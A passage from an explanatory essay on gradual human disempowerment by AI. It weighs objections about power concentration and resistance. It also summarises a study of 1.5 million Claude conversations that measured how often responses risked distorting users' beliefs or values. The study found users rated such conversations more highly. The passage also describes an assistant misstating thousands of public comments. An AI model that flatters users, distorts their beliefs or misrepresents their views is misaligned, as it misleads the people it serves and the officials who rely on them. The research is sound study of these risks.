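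*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that a slow transformation can still be different in kind from earlier ones. AI can take over decisions such as who should get a benefit, which electric motors never did. Slow change also makes correction easier only if somebody notices the change, which is harder when each step is too small for an auditor to detect.

### The case that people would keep some power

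*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, accepts that people might stop earning wages but doubts that they would all lose power. It argues that people would still own the companies and machines, and governments could tax AI's earnings at more than 50% and give the money to citizens. If AI systems did what their owners wanted and told them the truth, the leaders of the main countries and AI companies would see their own loss of power coming, and there would be few enough of them to agree to prevent it. It tentatively estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

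This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it is much less reassuring about elections and courts. A small group of owners and officials who no longer needed anyone else could ignore both. According to the notes, economic and political pressures could produce this outcome without anyone planning a coup.

The notes also suggest that society could prevent this by dealing with problems as they appear, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and AI could help them respond. Robodebt and Horizon are reasons to doubt that society would act quickly. Another suggestion in the notes is to give everyone an AI that represents their political interests. Such an assistant could help Ana find other applicants with similar scores and prepare an appeal. Many more people would then appeal, so the tribunal would need extra capacity or a way to settle similar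 cases together.

The economist Tyler Cowen replies in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) that an individual has almost no bargaining power against everyone else acting together, with or without AI, but that people rarely combine to take everything from one person. He expects an AI economy to stay fairly decentralised, with many human owners. His argument depends on that decentralisation. Someone who can switch employers or banks may still have little choice if one agency controls the benefits she needs.

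Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protests, strikes and new laws. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He expects skilled professionals who lose work to AI to be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

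The English pupils who protested against their exam grades and the doctors who complained about WISeR fit this account. But resistance doesn't always succeed, and Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. He also says that people whose jobs and businesses depend on AI could form a bloc to defend it. If a home-care agency tried to go back to caseworkers, the vendor's employees would have a strong reason to object, while the caseworkers it had dismissed might have taken other jobs.

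### What 1.5 million conversations show

Evidence on whether people already give up judgement to AI comes mostly from studies of individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for those that could lead someone to believe false things, adopt moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. For instance, some users asked for complete messages to romantic partners and appeared to send them word for word. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, and two also helped to write the paper on gradual disempowerment.

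The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 conversations involved a user who seemed severely vulnerable. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't explain the rise, which might reflect a change in who submitted ratings.

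Users rated these conversations more positively than average, so satisfaction ratings can miss the problem. If caseworkers also like advice that agrees with them, they may tell their agency that its AI system is helpful even as their decisions get worse.

The study can't show how often that happens in an agency. It measured the potential for harm, mostly without data on what people did afterwards, and it covered consumer chats, not decisions by officials. A caseworker may defer less because she is trained and answerable for her decisions, or more because she has 50 files to finish that day. The low rates also don't refute Kulveit and colleagues, who are mainly concerned about people losing their role in institutions, which could happen even if every conversation were harmless.

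One of Sharma and colleagues' examples does involve a public decision. Someone who wants to protect a forest is short of time, so she asks an AI assistant to write a comment on a plan to clear it. A few comments that misstated their senders' views would make little difference, but if thousands of people used the same assistant and it made the same mistake each time, officials might misjudge what the public wants.
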